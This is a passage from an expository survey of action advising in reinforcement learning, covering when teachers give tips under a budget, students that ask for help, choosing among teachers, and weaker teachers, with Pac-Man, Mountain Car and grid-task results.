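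The two kinds of student also needed advice at different times. The best teachers of 16-feature students gave most of their tips within the first 10 games. With 7-feature students, the best versions of importance advising, predictive advising and mistake correcting spread their tips over 20, 60 and 100 games, respectively. The 16-feature students had a simpler policy to learn and benefited from almost any schedule.

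Predictive advising matched mistake correcting only for the 16-feature students, even though the teacher predicted 79% of their actions correctly, compared with 86% for the 7-feature students. This happened because a wasted or late tip did less harm to the 16-feature students. Within each type of student, better prediction went with better results.

The gains in Mountain Car were smaller. Agents learn this task fairly quickly without help, and its states differ less in importance because no single move wins or loses an episode. Mistake correcting and importance advising had small advantages over the other rules. Predictive advising was no better than early advising because the teacher predicted only 45% of the students' actions correctly in one experiment and 52% in the other. Random guessing among the three actions would give 33%. The classifier used between 1,024 and 2,048 features but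 had only 150 to 500 training examples, all from the latest episode. Examples from earlier episodes would have given it more data, but the student had changed since then.

These results depend on a threshold that Torrey and Taylor chose with hindsight, by trying ten values for each teacher and reporting the best one for each pair of teacher and student. Early advising has no threshold, so it didn't benefit from this selection, and its deficit is probably somewhat exaggerated. The comparison between importance advising and mistake correcting is fairer because both were reported at the best of ten values. In practice, a teacher that meets a new student can't repeat the student's training ten times to find the right value.

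A bad threshold can cancel the benefit of teaching. When Taylor and colleagues taught a Q-learning student in Pac-Man, a threshold of 100 worked well, but with 250 so few states qualified for advice that the student did little better than one without a teacher. If the threshold is very low, nearly every state qualifies, and the teacher uses up its advice budget almost as fast as under early advising.

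The same article tested the rules in a small part of StarCraft, a war game. The student controls a Marine, which can shoot from a distance, against a Zergling, which wins any fight at close range. The best plan is to shoot from behind a barrier, which earns about 20 points. The student loses 0.3 points at every step, so wandering for the full 1,000 steps scores −300. The teacher had trained for 500 episodes, averaged 16.2 points and could give only 50 tips. Each curve averages 15 runs.

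Taylor and colleagues added a fifth rule, alternate advising, in which the teacher gives one tip every *m* steps so that the student can explore between tips. They left out predictive advising, which was harder to implement in StarCraft. All the rules did significantly better than no advice. Early, alternate and importance advising did not differ significantly, so saving tips for important states alone had no clear benefit in this task. Mistake correcting beat all three. The rules ranked in much the same order when the teacher was poorly trained.

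### Learning when to advise

A fixed threshold has another weakness, which Fachantidis and colleagues point out. The teacher may spend its whole budget on states that barely pass the threshold and have nothing left when a far more important one comes up. They therefore treated teaching as a reinforcement learning problem of its own. The teacher keeps the Q-values it learned while playing and learns a second set for the decision to advise or stay silent. The parts of this problem are:

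- **State:** the student's current state, the number of tips left, the student's progress (here, how many games it has played), and whether the last move followed a tip. If the student announces its intended action, the teacher can use that too.
- **Actions:** give a tip or stay silent. The tip is always the best action according to the teacher's first set of Q-values.
- **Reward:** the gain in Q-value from the tip, or 0 for silence.
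- **Episode:** a session that covers many of the student's games. It ends when the budget runs out or when the student has probably stopped improving.

The student's progress has to be part of the state because the student is now part of the teacher's environment, and it behaves differently in its fifth game than in its five-hundredth. The reward after a tip is

$$r_T = Q(s, a^*) - Q(s, \hat a)$$

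where *a\** is the advised action and *â* is the action used for comparison. In one version of the algorithm, which Fachantidis and colleagues called Q-Teaching, *â* is the action with the lowest Q-value, so the reward is simply *I*(*s*). In the other version, *â* is the action that the student announced, so a tip that only confirms the student's choice earns nothing.

Suppose the teacher uses the first version and has one tip left. The current state has an importance of 40, and the student will next reach a state with an importance of 300. Giving the tip now earns 40 and ends the session. Staying silent earns 0 now but saves the tip for the next state, where using it is worth 0.9 × 300 = 270 after applying a discount factor of 0.9. A teacher that has learned these values will wait. It would not need a threshold, because the second set of Q-values already includes the value of using the tip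 later.

An earlier approach from *Teacher-Student Framework*, known as Zimmer's method, also trained the teacher by reinforcement learning. The teacher's reward was based on the student's own reward, with a bonus when the student reached the goal in few steps. The method outperformed Torrey and Taylor's rules in Mountain Car, but the teacher had to follow a student's entire training to complete a single episode of its own.

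Fachantidis and colleagues compared both approaches with the older rules in Pac-Man. All the teachers gave advice from the same 7-feature policy, so only the timing differed. The table shows the students' average score over 1,000 games of training.

| Rule | Does the student announce its action? | 16-feature student | 7-feature student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake correcting | Yes | 2,086 | 3,430 |
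| Zimmer's method | Yes | 2,145 | 3,218 |
| Q-Teaching, compared with the worst action | Yes | 2,103 | 3,235 |
| Q-Teaching, compared with the student's action | Yes | 2,062 | 3,222 |
| Q-Teaching, compared with the worst action | No | 2,048 | 3,116 |
| Importance advising | No | 2,027 | 3,162 |
| Early advising | No | 1,910 | 3,113 |
| No advice | – | 1,485 | 3,080 |

Learning when to give advice did not clearly beat using a well-tuned threshold. Zimmer's method was significantly better than Q-Teaching for the 16-feature student, but mistake correcting was significantly better than every other rule for the 7-feature student. Q-Teaching and importance advising did not differ significantly when the students did not announce their actions.

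Knowing the student's intended action mattered more than learning when to give advice, at least for the stronger student, which used 7 features. Mistake correcting raised that student's average by 350 points, while importance advising raised it by 82. The gains were much closer for the 16-feature student, at 601 points with mistake correcting and 542 with importance advising.

The learned methods need no hand-tuned threshold, but they need many students to practise on. Each teacher in this comparison trained for 500 sessions. With Q-Teaching, a session lasted 18 to 42 of the student's games on average, or about 9,000 to 21,000 games in total. Zimmer's method needed all 1,000 games in each session, or 500,000 in total. This much training may be acceptable for a teacher that will help many students. The version of Q-Teaching that compares tips with the worst action suits this purpose better,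 because its rewards don't depend on how a particular student behaves. The version based on the student's action did worse than expected, probably because its rewards kept shifting as the student learned.

Q-Teaching also bases the teacher's reward on the teacher's own Q-values rather than on what the student learns. These values are accurate only if the student goes on to play as the teacher would, which a beginner usually doesn't. *Learning to Teach in Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning (2018)* trains teachers on a measure of the student's learning progress, which is closer to the real goal. Each agent in that system learns separate policies for doing the task, requesting advice and giving advice.

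In *The Assistance Dilemma (2026)*, a language-model tutor earns a reward based on how much its student improves between a test before the conversation and one after it. The tutor gets no feedback on individual turns, so it has to work out which of its interventions helped. The student is a language model whose weights stay fixed, so it can use what the tutor told it only while the conversation is in its context.

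The same limit applies to *AdviSD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, 2026), which trains a small model to advise frozen Gemini and Claude models. Before each turn, the adviser either gives advice or abstains. It trains partly on corrections to its past advice, and it learns more from a selection of them than from all of them. The selection favours cases where the advice seems to have affected the larger model's response. This resembles the reasoning behind mistake correcting. But the larger model needs the adviser again on the next task, so well-timed advice improves its performance without teaching it anything lasting.

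### Students that ask for advice

Under all of Torrey and Taylor's rules, the teacher has to watch the student until the budget runs out. Amir, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training*, measured how much attention this takes by counting the states the teacher had to look at and the games over which it had to stay available. Which count matters more depends on the setting. A person supervising a semi-autonomous car is in the car anyway but would rather not watch every move, whereas an expert who visits a laboratory to train a robot mainly wants the session to end soon.

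Their students played Pac-Man with the 7 features and had already trained alone for 100 games. Amir and colleagues compared mistake correcting with three rules under which the student asks for help:

- **Ask Important:** the gap between the student's own highest and lowest Q-values is above 50.
- **Ask Uncertain:** the same gap is below 30.
- **Ask Unfamiliar:** the state is unusually far from the most similar state that the student has already visited.

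Students taught by mistake correcting averaged 3,056 points after 200 games with the teacher, while students under the next best rule averaged 2,688. But the teacher had to look at 72,382 states, compared with at most 6,359 under the three rules in which the student asks for help. Early in training, a student is a poor judge of when it needs help because it relies on Q-values it has not yet learned accurately.

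Amir and colleagues then combined the two approaches. The student uses Ask Important to call for the teacher's attention. The teacher gives a tip only if its own Q-values show that the state is important and the student is about to make a mistake. After a tip, the teacher keeps watching until the student no longer needs correcting.

Students learned as well under this scheme as under mistake correcting, and the teacher looked at about 11% fewer states (64,711). However, teaching took 140 games, compared with 50 or 90 for mistake correcting (the paper gives both figures). The scheme worked better with students that had trained alone for 300 games. With them, the teacher looked at about 92,000 fewer states than under mistake correcting, and teaching took only 10 games longer.

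To check that the student's requests were informative, Amir and colleagues also tested students that asked at random half of the time. These students learned less and took up more of the teacher's attention. Ask Important produced many false alarms, but the teacher's check filtered them out. Ask Uncertain has the student ask when the gap between Q-values is small, which often means that the choice doesn't matter. When it was combined with the teacher's check, the student therefore seldom asked in the states where a tip would have helped most.

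One experiment showed that advice can also help a student that has stopped improving. The student first trained for 150 games in a version of Pac-Man without power pellets. When the pellets were back, it didn't learn to use them on its own, because it had settled on low weights for the features that describe them. With a teacher it improved quickly, much as Lin's docking robot did after a few demonstrations.

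Amir and colleagues doubt that importance is a good guide in tasks where the student can easily undo its mistakes, such as mapping new territory. They expect uncertainty and unfamiliarity to be more useful there.

Uncertainty can also work better if the student measures it differently. Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave the student's neural network several output layers, called heads, each of which makes its own estimate of every Q-value. The heads start out different and move closer together as the student gains experience. The student's uncertainty in a state is the variance of the heads' estimates, averaged over the actions:

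$$\mu(s) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a} \mathrm{var}\big(Q_1(s,a), \dots, Q_h(s,a)\big)$$

Here |*A*| is the number of actions and *h* is the number of heads. Suppose there are two actions and three heads. In a familiar state, every head gives both actions a Q-value of 0.5, so the uncertainty is 0. In a new state, the heads give "left" values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and "right" values of 0, 0.5 and 1. The variances are about 0.107 and 0.167, and their average, 0.137, is the uncertainty. The average Q-value of each action is 0.5 in both states, so Ask Uncertain would ask in both. With a threshold of 0.11, the value used in one of the experiments, the student with several heads asks only in the new state.

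This student did better than students with importance advising, advice at random moments or no advice, both in a small grid task and in the Atari game Pong. Importance advising requires a teacher with Q-values, but here the teacher only has to name an action when asked, so it could be a person or an older program. The teacher does have to be available and much better than random, but it doesn't have to watch the student or know anything about it beyond the state it is asking about.

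A simpler measure of experience is the number of times an agent has visited a state. In the robot football experiments of da Silva and colleagues, several agents learn together and advise each other, with separate budgets for asking and answering. An agent that has visited a state *n* times asks for advice with probability

$$P_{\text{ask}} = (1+\upsilon)^{-\sqrt{n}}$$

where υ is a positive constant. If υ is 1, the agent always asks on its first visit, asks a quarter of the time after 4 visits, and asks about 6% of the time after 16. The probability of answering a request rises with the adviser's own number of visits in a similar way. They avoided the importance formula because Q-values can vary widely before an agent has finished learning, which makes the gap between them misleading.

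Visit counts are of little use when states rarely repeat, as with screen images. *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning (2019)* uses two neural networks to estimate how familiar an agent is with a state. One is trained to reproduce the output of the other, and a small error suggests that the agent knows the state well. An adviser answers only if this error is below a threshold and, in one version, only if the state is also important. If several advisers answer, the student takes the majority's choice.

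Most of these methods replace the teacher's importance threshold with another number that someone has to set. *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty (2020)*, which compares several ways for students to ask, found no simple general strategy for spreading a budget across different cases. The settings need careful tuning to the task and the size of the budget. If the teacher becomes available late, a student that asks in new states may already have stopped asking.

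Another option is to let the student learn when to ask. In *EAPO (2025)*, a language model can consult an expert at any step while it trains on reasoning problems. Consulting is one of the model's actions, so it learns when to consult through reinforcement learning, along with the rest of its behaviour. At test time, the model works without the expert.

### Whether the teacher can help at all

Torrey and Taylor's rules assume that π(*s*) is the correct action. On harder tasks, the teacher may fail too, and a request for help then wastes budget. Zhang and colleagues studied this problem with language models that carry out tasks on simulated websites. The student was a small model, and the teacher was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which solved 84 of the 125 tasks in one test and 73 of the 150 in the other. When the student failed a task, the teacher could attempt it, and if the teacher succeeded, the student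 trained to prefer the teacher's steps to its own. This is closer to copying than to action advice, but it also requires deciding when to spend a limited budget.

Without any filter, the teacher failed to produce a usable demonstration in 41 of 87 calls in one run. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept a record of the teacher's successes and failures. After each new failure by the student, the system looks up the most similar earlier tasks and calculates the share that the teacher solved, giving more weight to the closest matches. It calls the teacher if that share is at least 30% or 35%, depending on the test. It also calls the teacher if the record contains too few similar tasks, because the record would otherwise never show whether the teacher can solve them.

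In a replay of recorded failures, this filter needed 45 calls to collect 20 usable demonstrations, while random selection needed about 57. The full system also trained the student on only part of each demonstration, mainly the steps to which the student assigned the lowest probability. Across two tests and two training methods, it made 22.6% fewer calls to the teacher on average and used about half as much computation for training. The number of tasks the student solved at the first attempt rose by 3 in one of the four comparisons and fell by 2 to 4 in the other three, so these reductions may have slightly hurt the student's performance.

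## Which trained agents make good teachers

A record of past successes helps to decide whether a particular teacher is worth asking. When several trained agents could teach, the one with the highest score may not be the best teacher. An agent's score depends mainly on how it acts in the states it usually visits, but a beginner's mistakes lead it into many other states, where a high scorer may have little experience.

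### Specialists and polymaths

In *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2018) studied this with a simulated robot that cleans a table. A cup stands on the left or right side, and the robot has to move it out of the way to wipe both sides with a sponge. The robot has seven actions: get, drop, go left, go right, go home (where the sponge starts), clean and abort. Each of the 53 states specifies what the robot is holding, where its hand is, where the cup is and which sides are clean. Finishing the task earns a reward of 1. A mistake that makes it impossible to continue, such as reaching for the cup while holding the sponge, earns −1 and ends the episode. Every other step earns −0.01.

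The robot can finish by a short route with 23 states or a long one with 31. Cruz and colleagues trained 100 agents, each alone for 3,000 episodes, using Sarsa with 10% random moves. Some agents came to prefer the short route and others the long one. Cruz and colleagues called both kinds specialists, and called agents that used the two routes about equally polymaths. The table describes one agent of each kind.

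| Agent | Average visits per state | Spread of visits (standard deviation) | Average reward per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-route specialist | 1,121 | 1,571 | 0.111 |
| Long-route specialist | 1,561 | 1,629 | −0.178 |
| Polymath | 1,308 | 948 | −0.004 |

The short-route specialist earned the most reward, but it never visited a group of states away from its usual route. Its Q-values in those states did not clearly favor any action, so its advice to a student there is little better than a guess.

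Cruz and colleagues therefore proposed choosing the teacher *T\** from the set of trained agents *A* by the spread of its visits:

$$T^* = \arg\min_{i \in A} \sigma_i$$

Here σ*ᵢ* is the standard deviation of agent *i*'s visit counts across the states. An agent that visited four states 100 times each has a standard deviation of 0. An agent that visited two of those states 200 times each and never visited the other two has a standard deviation of 100, so the rule picks the first agent. In the cleaning task, the rule picks the polymath.

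The short-route specialist and the polymath then each taught 100 students, giving advice with a probability of 25%. The specialist's students collected reward faster than students without a teacher, but the two groups performed similarly after about 400 episodes. The polymath's students learned faster and reached a higher reward. How often they visited each state also varied much less from student to student.

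This is probably because an untrained student wanders onto both routes. The polymath could give useful advice on either, while the specialist often had to guess, and a wrong guess can end the episode with a penalty. Cruz and colleagues also varied the share of wrong advice, and even a small share noticeably reduced the benefit of advice.

The polymath's low reward is weaker evidence about its skill than it seems, because the rewards in the table are averages over all 3,000 training episodes, including early failures and random moves. A run without mistakes earns roughly 0.7 to 0.8 on either route, so all three agents must have failed often during training. The averages don't show how well each agent could do the task by the end of training.

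The comparison also covers only one polymath and one specialist. With 100 students each, it shows fairly reliably that this polymath taught better than this specialist, but not that polymaths generally do. Cruz and colleagues had 100 trained agents and could have tested across all 100 whether those with a smaller spread taught better, but they report no such test. The task also suits their rule unusually well, because it is tiny and has exactly two routes.

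Evenly spread visits are only a proxy for knowing the right action. The standard deviation grows with the number of visits, so an agent that stopped training early would have a small spread but little knowledge. Dividing the spread by the average number of visits corrects for this. The polymath still ranks best, at 0.73, but the long-route specialist (1.04) now ranks ahead of the short-route one (1.40). The rule also doesn't measure what the agent learned from its visits. A more direct test would ask each candidate for advice in states that beginners reach and measure how well the advice works.

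### Which policy to advise from

Visit counts are not very useful in Pac-Man, so Fachantidis and colleagues compared teachers by how they had learned and how consistent their scores were. They were concerned that a teacher's Q-values could mislead a student that soon returns to its own policy. For example, a teacher might advise a student to pass up nearby food and head for a distant power pellet. This advice helps only if the student keeps going, and a beginner may turn back after one move.

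They trained five Q-learning agents that differed only in their discount factor (0.05, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 or 0.999). A sixth agent used R-learning, which has no discount factor and instead compares each reward with ρ, a running estimate of the average reward per step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(r - \rho + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)$$

An action has a high value under this rule if it leads to better-than-average rewards for a while.

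After 1,000 games of training, each agent played 500 games alone. The agent with a discount factor of 0.9 averaged 3,634 points, far ahead of the others, and the R-learning agent came last with 2,493. Each agent then taught students with each of the five discount factors, giving one tip every four moves until it had given 1,000. Fachantidis and colleagues ran 30 trials of each pairing.

The two best teachers were the R-learning agent and the agent with a discount factor of 0.999. The R-learning agent improved the scores of all five kinds of student, even though it was the worst player. The other agent had averaged only 2,608 points alone. Giving the teacher and the student the same discount factor did not help consistently. When both had a discount factor of 0.2, the student did significantly worse than with no teacher, an effect called negative transfer.

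Fachantidis and colleagues found that the two best teachers also had the steadiest scores, each with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) of 0.28. The figure was 0.33 for the best player and above 0.4 for the other three agents. The researchers think steadiness matters because occasional advice has to be good whatever the student does next.

This comparison again has only one agent of each kind, so Fachantidis and colleagues also trained 30 Q-learning agents with identical settings, which learned different policies by chance. Teachers with a lower coefficient of variation tended to have better students (a correlation of −0.3), as did teachers with higher average scores (0.3). The first correlation was statistically significant and the second narrowly missed significance. The correlations are the same size, so the experiment doesn't show that steadiness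 is a better guide than average score. The coefficient also falls when the average score rises, so it partly measures skill. Both correlations are modest and leave most of the difference between good and bad teachers unexplained.

The average error relative to the Q-value measures how far a teacher's Q-values were from settling. Teachers with larger errors played much worse (a correlation of −0.66) but taught about as well as the others.

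Stronger language models are not always better teachers either. *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, 2026) found that two stronger models taught a student worse than an improved copy of the student did.

### Teachers that see more than their students

A teacher can also be unsuitable because it relies on information that the student lacks. Developers often train a teacher with full information about a simulated world, such as a map, and then train a student to copy it using only a camera. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) instead restricts the teacher during training so that it learns behaviour the student can reproduce. The method transfers the teacher's policy directly rather than through advice, but the same problem affects teachers that give advice.

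In one task, Corners, an agent starts at the centre of a 9-by-9 grid and has 60 moves to reach a target in one of the four corners. Only the teacher can see which corner it is, and it goes straight there. A student that copies the teacher has examples of the teacher heading for every corner from the same starting position, so the student can only guess which corner is right. Students trained on recordings of the teacher reached the target in 24% of episodes. They would have done better to search the corners one after another, but the teacher never demonstrates this because it doesn't need to.

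More copying can't solve this problem, which also affects the student with simpler features that Fachantidis and colleagues imagined. Mammadov and colleagues call the resulting loss of performance the imitation gap. RAIL reduces it as follows:

1. The teacher acts with its current policy. At every step, the system records what the teacher observes and what the student would observe in the same state.
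2. Two neural networks, called encoders, turn these observations into lists of numbers. Training makes the teacher's list and the student's list similar if they come from the same state and different if they don't.
3. Reinforcement learning improves the policy, which receives only the teacher's list as input. The encoders stay fixed during this step.
4. After many rounds of the first three steps, the student uses the finished policy with its own encoder.

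The main loss in step 2, for the teacher's list in state *i*, is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(z_i^T \cdot z_i^S / \tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_i^T \cdot z_j^S / \tau)}$$

Here *zᵢᵀ* and *zᵢˢ* are the teacher's and student's lists for state *i*, and their product measures how similar they are. The sum covers all states in the current batch, and τ controls how strongly differences in similarity count. The loss is low when the teacher's list resembles the student's list for the same state more than its lists for other states. A second loss compares the student's list with the teacher's lists in the same way. At the start of an episode in Corners, the student's observation contains no information about the target, so the target can't help to match the lists and the loss doesn't train the encoder to keep it. Two further terms pull matching lists closer together and stop changes in the encoders from disrupting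 the policy.

Step 3 keeps the encoders fixed because reinforcement learning would otherwise train the teacher's encoder to include the target, which would help the teacher earn reward. When Mammadov and colleagues let the teacher's encoder train this way, the teacher still succeeded every time in Corners, but the student's success rate fell from 100% to 28%. With the encoders fixed, a separate network trained to guess the target from the teacher's list was right 25.4% of the time, which is about chance.

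RAIL was also tested in three more tasks. In TunnelVision, the agent crosses a grid with obstacles. The teacher sees all the neighbouring squares, while the student sees only the three in front and has to turn to see others. In CollectHealth, the teacher knows where five boxes are in a room, while the student has only camera images. In QuarterCheetah, a simulated robot has to run fast, and the student sees only half of the image. The table shows the students' results, averaged over five runs, with success rates in the first three columns and a score in the last.

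| How the student learned | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth | QuarterCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying recordings of the teacher | 24% | 12% | 28% | −268 |
| Copying the teacher's answers in states the student reached | 38% | 15% | 84% | −484 |
| Copying a teacher penalized for actions that are hard to copy | 37% | 74% | 49% | 721 |
| RAIL | 100% | 100% | 98% | 2,510 |
| Reinforcement learning without a teacher | 100% | 100% | 78% | 1,824 |

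Students without a teacher solved Corners and TunnelVision completely, so copying an unsuitable teacher was worse than having none. RAIL did better than learning alone only in the two tasks with camera images. In a control experiment that removed the information gap, the older copying methods matched or came close to the teacher, which supports the idea that the gap had caused their failures.

Mammadov and colleagues did not test occasional advice, but in Corners a teacher that knows the target would give contradictory advice for the same position in different episodes. A teacher trained with RAIL could instead advise a search that works without knowing the target. However, its developers must know what the student will observe before they train the teacher, so it suits only one kind of student.

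### Choosing among several teachers

A student with several teachers has to decide which one to follow. Mesto and Cruz's *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning* (December 2025) describes two experiments on this choice in a 10-by-10 grid. In both, a teacher's availability is the probability that it responds, and its accuracy is the probability that it recommends the action it gives the highest Q-value. When its advice is wrong, it recommends the action it gives the lowest.

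In the first experiment, five teachers had each learned to reach a different goal, and the student's goal changed every 10 episodes. The student always consulted the teacher whose goal was closest to its current one. It gained 10 points for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for every other step. Mesto and Cruz tested five levels each of availability and accuracy, from 0.2 to 1, and ran each of the 25 combinations 50 times.

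| Availability and accuracy | Average reward | Episodes in which the student reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| No teachers | −15.83 | 18.1% |
| 0.2 each | −14.85 | 18.1% |
| 0.6 each | 0.45 | 52.3% |
| 1.0 each | 9.23 | 85.0% |

The figures in the last row are inconsistent, because a student that earns at most 10 points in 85% of its episodes and loses points in the rest must average less than 8.5. The overall trend is still clear, and accuracy had a larger effect than availability.

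Mesto and Cruz conclude that advice helps only if availability and accuracy are both at least 0.6. They tested no values between 0.4 and 0.6, so the thresholds could be anywhere in that range. The accuracy threshold may arise because wrong tips cancel out correct ones. If a correct tip moves the student one square towards the goal and a wrong tip moves it one square away, a student receiving tips with accuracy ω gains an average of ω − (1 − ω) = 2ω − 1 squares per tip. This is −0.2 at an accuracy of 0.4 and +0.2 at 0.6. This explanation assumes that every wrong tip is the worst possible one, and the threshold would probably be lower if wrong tips were random.

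The rewards were also measured during training with advice switched on, and at full availability the teacher chooses every move. In another test, the teachers misjudged the goal's position. Errors of about one square raised the success rate from 66% to 77%, perhaps because they made the student explore more, while errors of about three squares lowered it to 41%.

The paper's main claim, that students prefer cautious teachers, comes from the second experiment. The goal now stayed in one corner, and all five teachers had learned to reach it, but with different rewards.

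| Teacher | Reward for reaching the goal | Reward for every other step |
|---|---|---|
| High reward | 100 | −0.1 |
| Low penalty | 10 | −0.01 |
| Balanced | 10 | −0.1 |
| High penalty | 10 | −1 |
| Conservative | 5 | −0.05 |

At each step *t*, the student consulted the teacher with the highest total reward so far:

$$T_t^* = \arg\max_i \sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1} r_i(\tau)$$

Here *rᵢ*(τ) is the reward credited to teacher *i* at step τ. The student chose the conservative teacher 93.16% of the time, the high-reward teacher 1.49%, and the other three combined 5.35%. Mesto and Cruz interpret this preference as risk aversion and suggest that it could make robots safer.

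But the student did not learn this preference. Its Q-values are for moves, not teachers, and the experimenters fixed the formula that selects the teacher. The teachers don't offer the student different rewards either, since they give it only the name of an action.

Mesto and Cruz attribute the result to teachers with smaller step penalties building up higher totals. This implies that each total uses that teacher's own reward scale, and if so, the totals are not comparable. A student that reaches the goal in 18 moves would score 98.3 points on the high-reward teacher's scale, 4.15 on the conservative teacher's and −7 on the high-penalty teacher's.

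The reward scales don't correspond to cautious and risky behaviour. The conservative teacher's rewards are exactly half the balanced teacher's, and multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which actions are best. For all five teachers, the best policy is to take a shortest path to the goal, because every extra step lowers the total reward and moves have no random effects that would make a longer route safer.

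The explanation based on step penalties also predicts the wrong teacher, since the student rarely chose the one with the low penalty. While the student is still failing to reach the goal, each use of a teacher lowers that teacher's total by its step penalty. The formula always picks the highest total, which keeps the totals roughly level, so it should use the low-penalty teacher about five times as often as the conservative one. The low-penalty teacher also gains more when the student succeeds.

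Part of the result probably comes from adding up rewards instead of averaging them. Once a teacher has a positive total, every success raises it, and the formula has no step for trying the others to see if they are better. A small early lead can become permanent, which would explain why one teacher dominates but not why it is the conservative one. The teachers also differed in where they started training and how much they explored. If Mesto and Cruz list these settings in the same order as the teachers, the conservative one explored the most, with 30% random moves, and may have known more of the grid. The experiment can't separate these possibilities, so the 93% figure is not good evidence that reinforcement learning students prefer cautious teachers.

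A fairer method is to judge every teacher by the student's own reward. Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Multiple Independent Advisors in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, have the student learn a value *H*(*s*, *i*) for following adviser *i* from state *s*. Leaving out the actions of the other agents in the game, the update is

$$H(s,i) \leftarrow H(s,i) + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma H(s',i) - H(s,i)\big)$$

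All advisers are now on the same scale, and the student can trust different ones in different states. Early values are unreliable, so the advisers also vote. The score of an action is the highest value among the advisers who recommend it, plus the sum of its other supporters' values divided by the number of visits to the state. Suppose two advisers with values of 0.4 recommend "left" and one with a value of 0.6 recommends "right". On the first visit, "left" wins by 0.8 to 0.6. On the fourth, its score is 0.4 + 0.4/4 = 0.5, so "right" wins. The student relies on advisers less over time and eventually acts alone.

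Voting can fail if most of the teachers have learned something that no longer applies. Giving more weight to confident teachers may not help, because they can be confident about a goal that has since moved. In *The Consensus Paradox*, Mesto and Cruz (2026) gave a student four expert teachers in a grid where the goal kept changing. The student succeeded in 32.3% of cases when the teachers voted, weighted by confidence, and in 34.5% when it picked a teacher at random. The difference is small, but combining the experts gave no benefit.

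*Learn from Whoever Is Right* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains language models with teachers chosen separately for each question. It uses one teacher each for chemistry, physics and materials science. The teacher for the matching subject answered only 52.9% of the training questions correctly, but at least one of the three was right on 65.7%. Each teacher therefore first answers the question privately, and only those that get it right may comment on the student's wrong answers. One student model's accuracy in its weakest subject rose by 14.8 points, but another model did not benefit. The method needs a known correct answer for every training question, which a game like Pac-Man does not provide for individual moves.

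## Teachers that are weaker than the student or still learning

A teacher in a game usually can't check a tip against a known answer before giving it, so some of its tips will be second-best. A second-best tip can still help if it is better than the action the student would otherwise have taken. Beginners choose so badly that even a mediocre agent can often suggest something better.

### What a tip has to beat

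The immediate gain from a tip in state *s* is

$$G(s) = Q(s, a_T) - \sum_a \pi_S(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a)$$

Here *a_T* is the advised action, and π*_S*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the student would have chosen action *a* without advice. *Q* is the true value of each action, not either agent's estimate of it.

Suppose three actions give rewards of 500, 400 and 100. The teacher's features don't capture what makes the first action best, so it always advises the second. A beginner that picks at random gets 333 on average, so following the advice gains it 67. Once the student has learned to take the best action, apart from 5% random moves, it gets about 492 on average, and following the same advice lowers its average reward by about 92.

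The benefit therefore ends state by state, as the student catches up with the teacher. A student may already be better than its teacher at hunting ghosts but still need help escaping them.

The formula leaves out what the student learns from taking the advised action. If the student follows the advice, it learns that the second action is worth about 400. Once it tries the first action by itself, it learns that this action is worth 500 and prefers it from then on. An advised student can therefore surpass a weak teacher, provided that it sometimes acts alone. Training a strong language model on a weaker one's answers raises a different problem, because the student is trained to copy the teacher's choices.

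### Teachers with different features and learning rules

Torrey and Taylor tested teachers weaker than their students in Pac-Man by pairing agents with different features. They expected this to be the hardest case for teaching and thought the advice might even do harm. The 16-feature agents settle near 2,600 points and learn to eat most of the pellets and an occasional ghost. The 7-feature agents settle near 3,800 points and learn to catch more ghosts. An agent that moves at random averages 250, so the weaker teachers are still far better than a beginner.

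They also paired agents with different learning rules in Pac-Man, and agents with coarser and finer state descriptions in Mountain Car. The table shows which of the four timing rules significantly beat no advice, and how often the teacher correctly predicted the student's next action under predictive advising.

| Task | Teacher | Student | Correct predictions | Rules that beat no advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
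| Pac-Man | 7 features | 16 features | 61% | All four |
| Pac-Man | 16 features | 7 features | 86% | Mistake correcting and predictive advising |
| Pac-Man | Q-learning | Sarsa | 80% | All four |
| Pac-Man | Sarsa | Q-learning | 81% | All four |
| Mountain Car | Coarse description | Fine description | 59% | All four |
| Mountain Car | Fine description | Coarse description | 44% | All four |

The low-scoring teachers helped the high-scoring students only with mistake correcting and predictive advising. Early advising and importance advising made no significant difference to these students. No teacher harmed its student, whether the teacher was the higher or lower scorer, and the 7-feature students later outscored their 16-feature teachers.

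The 7-feature students would have overtaken their 16-feature teachers anyway, since 7-feature agents pass 2,600 points without any help. The advice made them learn faster and did not hold them back afterwards, but it had little time to work. In the later Pac-Man experiments by Fachantidis and colleagues, untaught 7-feature students averaged 3,080 points over their first 1,000 games, already above the 16-feature teachers' level. This fits Torrey and Taylor's finding that these teachers did best when they gave all their advice quickly, before the students surpassed them.

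The short time probably also explains why only the two rules that save tips for the student's mistakes worked. But predictive advising needs good predictions. The 7-feature teachers predicted their 16-feature students much less accurately, and for that pair predictive advising did slightly worse than importance advising.

Mistake correcting is risky when the teacher is weak. It counts any action that differs from the teacher's choice as a mistake, and as the student improves, more of these differences are the teacher's own errors. A high threshold of 250 worked best for the 16-feature teachers. It limited their advice to states where they estimated a large gap between the best and worst actions, such as when escaping a nearby ghost. A weak player is more likely to choose correctly in those states than when choosing between two similar routes.

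In the other pairings, the teacher and student differ more in learning algorithm or state description than in skill. The Q-learning and Sarsa agents finished only about 200 points apart in Pac-Man, and the two state descriptions in Mountain Car led to about the same final score. Teaching worked as well between agents with different descriptions as between agents with the same one. Students with the finer description gained more, because they had more states to explore and advice led them to the important ones sooner.

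### How a small budget protects the student

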